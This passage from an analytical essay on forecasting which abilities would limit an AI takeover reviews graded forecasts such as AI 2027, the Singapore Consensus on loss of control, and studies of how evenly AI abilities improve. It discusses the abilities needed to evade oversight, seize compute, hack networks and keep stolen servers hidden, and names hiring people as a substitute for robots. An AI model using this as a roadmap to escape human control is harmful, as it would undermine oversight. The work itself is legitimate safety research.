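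Both claims that no longer hold concerned work that a computer can check automatically, which is one of the reasons Toner gave for uneven progress. Robot dexterity is much harder to check this way. Memory storage fits the pattern less well, because it also involves only software yet did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Only *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, sets out a full sequence of bottlenecks. They expected research judgement to become the limit in March 2027, once AI had mastered coding. They were right about the ability but not the timing, because the two research projects of mid-2026 failed for lack of judgement before AI had fully mastered coding.

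The next bottleneck is hard to identify while the current one keeps a system from reaching it. In AISI's Cooling Tower network, for example, a model got stuck in the office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. To find the next bottleneck, testers have to help the system past the current one, as METR did in 2023 by giving its agents online accounts.

### The 2025 consensus on loss of control

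*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) made a broader claim that didn't depend on any single ability. The paper set out research priorities from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It stated that evidence was growing for all the abilities an AI would need to undermine human control, but that these were still insufficient for a loss of control. It quoted that year's International AI Safety Report, which found "broad consensus" that current abilities were insufficient. According to the same report, experts disagreed about the next several years, with some considering loss of control implausible and others considering it likely.

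The abilities Song and colleagues list are autonomous planning, evading oversight, persuasion, obtaining money and computing power, cyberattacks and AI research. By late 2026, strong new evidence had appeared on at least three of them: agents had broken into real companies, models had out-argued champion debaters, and AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. The judgement may well still be correct. Bengio and colleagues repeated it in February 2026, though that was before the summer's break-ins. Nobody has since shown a system combining the abilities for long enough.

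The statement that AI lacks the abilities needed for a takeover can stay true for a long time because it doesn't specify how many are missing. If a takeover needs six abilities, the statement is true whether AI lacks all six or only one, so it doesn't show whether the number is shrinking. A list of the missing abilities and how far AI is from each would go out of date sooner but be far more useful.

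### Forecasts of speed and forecasts of order

Forecasts of AI progress can predict when AI will reach some level or the order in which its abilities will arrive. Most forecasts that have been graded predict dates, and they can be badly wrong about those dates and still be right about the bottleneck.

The most detailed grading is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the group preferred to average by category.

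Some individual predictions were too high and others too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon for coding advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

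If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid advance that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

If every ability improved more slowly than forecast by the same proportion, the order of the bottlenecks would not change. In the invented example of intrusion, planning and physical operation, if progress ran at 65% of the assumed pace, the bottleneck would still pass from planning to physical operation, but at 23 months instead of 15, and completion would take 92 months instead of 60. Only an error that affects some abilities more than others can change the order.

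*AI 2027* was fairly accurate about the order in which AI capabilities would arrive. The AI Futures Project found that AI was helping a good deal with coding and less with the rest of AI research, as the scenario implied. The project could not yet judge the scenario's prediction that training a model to code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. In early 2026, models were clearly strong at helping human hackers, but it was unclear how well they could hack alone. The July break-in largely settled that they could hack well alone, as the scenario had predicted.

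The definitions guaranteed part of this success. A system that can do all the mental work of AI research can also do the coding, so the superhuman researcher could not have arrived before the superhuman coder. The real test of the scenario's order is whether computing power becomes the main limit after research judgement, which has not happened yet.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a lot. They moved later during 2025. Then, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Throughout these revisions, the group still expected AI to automate coding first.

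Other forecasters have also misjudged the speed of AI progress, in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey run by AI Digest. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, found that they had underestimated some benchmark results. Neither survey shows whether the respondents knew which abilities would lag.

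*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. This error about who would have the technology matters for takeover scenarios because a freely available model does not have to escape from its developer.

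### Sudden waves or a rising tide

How long a forecast of the bottleneck holds depends partly on whether AI abilities improve suddenly or gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two possibilities. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at tasks of every length.

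The MIT researchers gave 41 language models more than 12,000 examples of written work drawn from over 6,600 tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of each job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without changes. By that standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

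Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The decline is roughly four times as steep in METR's software data. Newer models were better by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models of the same age were better mainly on short ones. MIT FutureTech's April 2026 summary, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, concludes that crashing waves are the exception.

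Mertens and colleagues looked for errors that could explain why their curve differs from METR's. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its curve. Errors in estimating how long tasks take could make their own curve look too flat, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the kind of work is a more likely explanation, because METR's tasks mostly have one correct result, while much office work has many acceptable ones.

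The flat curve complicates measuring shortfalls in doublings. In the MIT data, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But raising the success rate from 50% to 80% at a fixed length takes about 17 doublings, or nearly four years at that pace, compared with 2 to 2.6 doublings in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. Failure rates in their data halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

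If AI improves gradually across many tasks, long plans become possible slowly. An example is a plan with ten independent steps that each succeed 60% of the time at first, where each step's failure rate halves every two and a half years.

| Years from now | Chance at one step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 60% |

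The similar plan based on METR's data went from almost no chance of success to an even chance in about 18 months. With a rising tide, people would have years to see a bottleneck weakening. The order of the bottlenecks would also be more stable, because newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most types of job. With crashing waves, a forecast could fail between one round of tests and the next.

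The components probably don't all behave the same way. Breaking into a network resembles METR's tasks, since an attempt either works or doesn't. Managing people and writing persuasive letters are closer to the work in the MIT study.

The study provides no evidence about physical components, because it tested only the written part of each job, such as drafting a maintenance plan. This is why installation, maintenance and repair could have the highest success rate of any type of job, 69%, even though these jobs include some of the manual work that AI is furthest from doing. The lowest rate, just under 50%, was in law. The prompts also supplied all the necessary information and asked for no more than 700 words, so the models did not have to find information, use other software or correct their work over several days.

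### One general ability or many separate ones

If a single ability drove all AI progress, every shortfall would shrink together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such an ability in the test results behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses principal component analysis, which combines many scores into a few that keep most of the differences between models.

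The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed contributes to it positively, so a model that is good at science questions tends to be good at programming and puzzles too. Models score high on a second, much weaker component if they are good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers are all versions of Claude. The remaining components look like random noise.

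Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures may overstate how closely AI's abilities are linked. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated in a group of people that included small children.

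Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. The "deep" explanation is that models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

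The two explanations lead to different forecasts for takeover scenarios. If the deep one is right, an index of general ability is a good guide to when each component will be ready, even one that nobody is trying to improve. If the contingent one is right, the bottleneck depends on what developers choose to train, and an investor's spending plans could predict it better than any benchmark. Abilities that customers pay for, such as programming, would arrive early. Abilities that few customers want, such as keeping a stolen server running unnoticed, might lag until someone trained them or they improved as a side effect of other training.

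Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual task that developers have not trained models for, to see whether scores on it follow general ability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

Even if AI abilities were perfectly correlated, AI could still be bad at some things. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Every new model could be better than the last at both mathematics and counting coffee mugs, yet still be far better than people at mathematics and worse than them at counting mugs. This unevenness makes it hard to place people and models on one scale. Because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four separate scales instead. Researchers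 also disagree about how many abilities explain the scores of models alone. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three and another that found a single general ability.

The factor analysis is therefore better evidence of whether abilities improve together than of how far behind each one is. Forecasting the bottleneck requires knowing both, and none of the benchmarks in the general component measures the ability to repair a power line.

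### Whether AI will remove its own weaknesses

Mollick's November 2026 essay on One Useful Thing shows that AI's remaining weaknesses in computer work have become hard to describe. He asked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public building projects and read the agendas of 201 local governments for its first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said the plan would have impressed him if a team of his students had produced it. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, but thought it could make a real attempt with a few hours of human help a week.

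In another test, the model turned a demanding 1941 poetry course into a website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was childish. Each time Mollick complained, the model fixed the problem in minutes, but it hadn't noticed any of the problems itself. The agents that drafted failing research papers had similar trouble noticing problems, and they were far worse at acting on criticism.

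A weakness like this offers little protection if a person can correct it with an occasional remark. It also makes the bottleneck harder to track. Testers can count how often a model gives the wrong number of mugs, but Mollick could not always tell whether he was seeing bad taste, a flaw in the model or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

Some people expect such weaknesses to disappear because AI will learn to fix them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra worries that companies could rely almost entirely on simulations and internal work to build a system that learns new tasks from very few examples. When they used it outside the company, it would quickly pick up skills that no earlier product had shown. Forecasts of the bottleneck would then fail all at once, because each lagging ability would catch up soon after somebody needed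 it.

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how quickly AI can advance. An AI system has to learn about unusual cases from real work in real organisations, which takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects for its mistakes. He also distinguishes between tasks where errors do little harm, such as drafting a report, and tasks where they can do serious harm, such as spending a customer's money. He thinks AI agents lag at the second kind because they are unreliable, and he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would fix that. If he is right, weaknesses at high-stakes real-world tasks will persist, and forecasts that name them as the bottleneck will continue to hold.

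They agreed that if training on games and simulations improved performance at messy, open-ended tasks, that would be strong evidence against a speed limit. Narayanan also said he would change many of his views if AI companies were quickly letting their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move significant amounts of money.

Evidence from 2026 partly meets this test. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its research work resembles the team-leader part, but there is no comparable figure for purchases or money. The Hugging Face break-in is probably the best example of skills carrying over to a situation that nobody had set up as training. But it also involved code and computers, so better robots trained mainly in simulation would be more convincing evidence.

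Some bottlenecks may last even as AI improves. Narayanan points out that running a company successfully means doing it better than competitors, who can use the same AI. In a related example from Cotra, a test measures the share of open problems on a programming website that AI solves instead of people. Programmers will give AI every problem it can solve, so the problems left for people will always be the ones it can't. Anyone who looks only at those will conclude that AI has hit a limit, even if the list is changing quickly.

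Morris and colleagues propose tracking the jaggedness index across model generations. They suggest that training on tasks with checkable answers could make models more uneven, while more or different training data could make them less so. A steadily falling index would support the view that AI is losing its weaknesses, though it would not show which ones.

### What would make a forecast last

A forecast of the bottleneck is easier to rely on if it includes a measure of how far AI falls short, which requires measuring both the level AI has reached and the level the task demands. Most of the seven claims rest on a measurement of AI's level, but none includes a measurement of the level a takeover would demand. They therefore show that AI was failing, but not how close it was to succeeding. AISI's simulated networks allow a better measurement of the shortfall, because taking over the whole network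 is a fixed goal and testers can count the steps a model has completed.

The forecast also needs a measured rate of improvement for the same ability, with a range. A general index is a poor substitute unless the deep explanation is right. The measurement should cover success rates as well as task lengths, because 17 doublings made little difference in the MIT data.

A forecast can be right about an ability but wrong about the scenario if AI can use a substitute for that ability. Listing the substitutes would guard against this error. Hendrycks and colleagues made an unusually good list for memory, which included context windows and search tools, although they meant it as a warning against being misled. For robots the list would include hired people, and for judgement it would include staff who tell a model that its work is dull. Each substitute needs its own estimate of speed and of how far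 it falls short of the ability it replaces.

Finally, the forecast should give a date for measuring again. The forecaster can calculate it by using the fast end of the range in the formula for when the bottleneck passes from one component to another. In the invented example, if planning might double every three months instead of every four, the bottleneck could move after 3 / (1/3 − 1/20) = 10.6 months instead of 15, so the next measurement should take place within ten months. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which is a useful habit.

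Rechecking the intrusion claim after ten months would have been soon enough, since it held for at least 13. Robot dexterity changes more slowly, so a yearly test may be enough. But a forecaster who expects robots to remain the bottleneck should check more often whether AI can hire and direct people, because that could make the forecast wrong even if robots were still clumsy.
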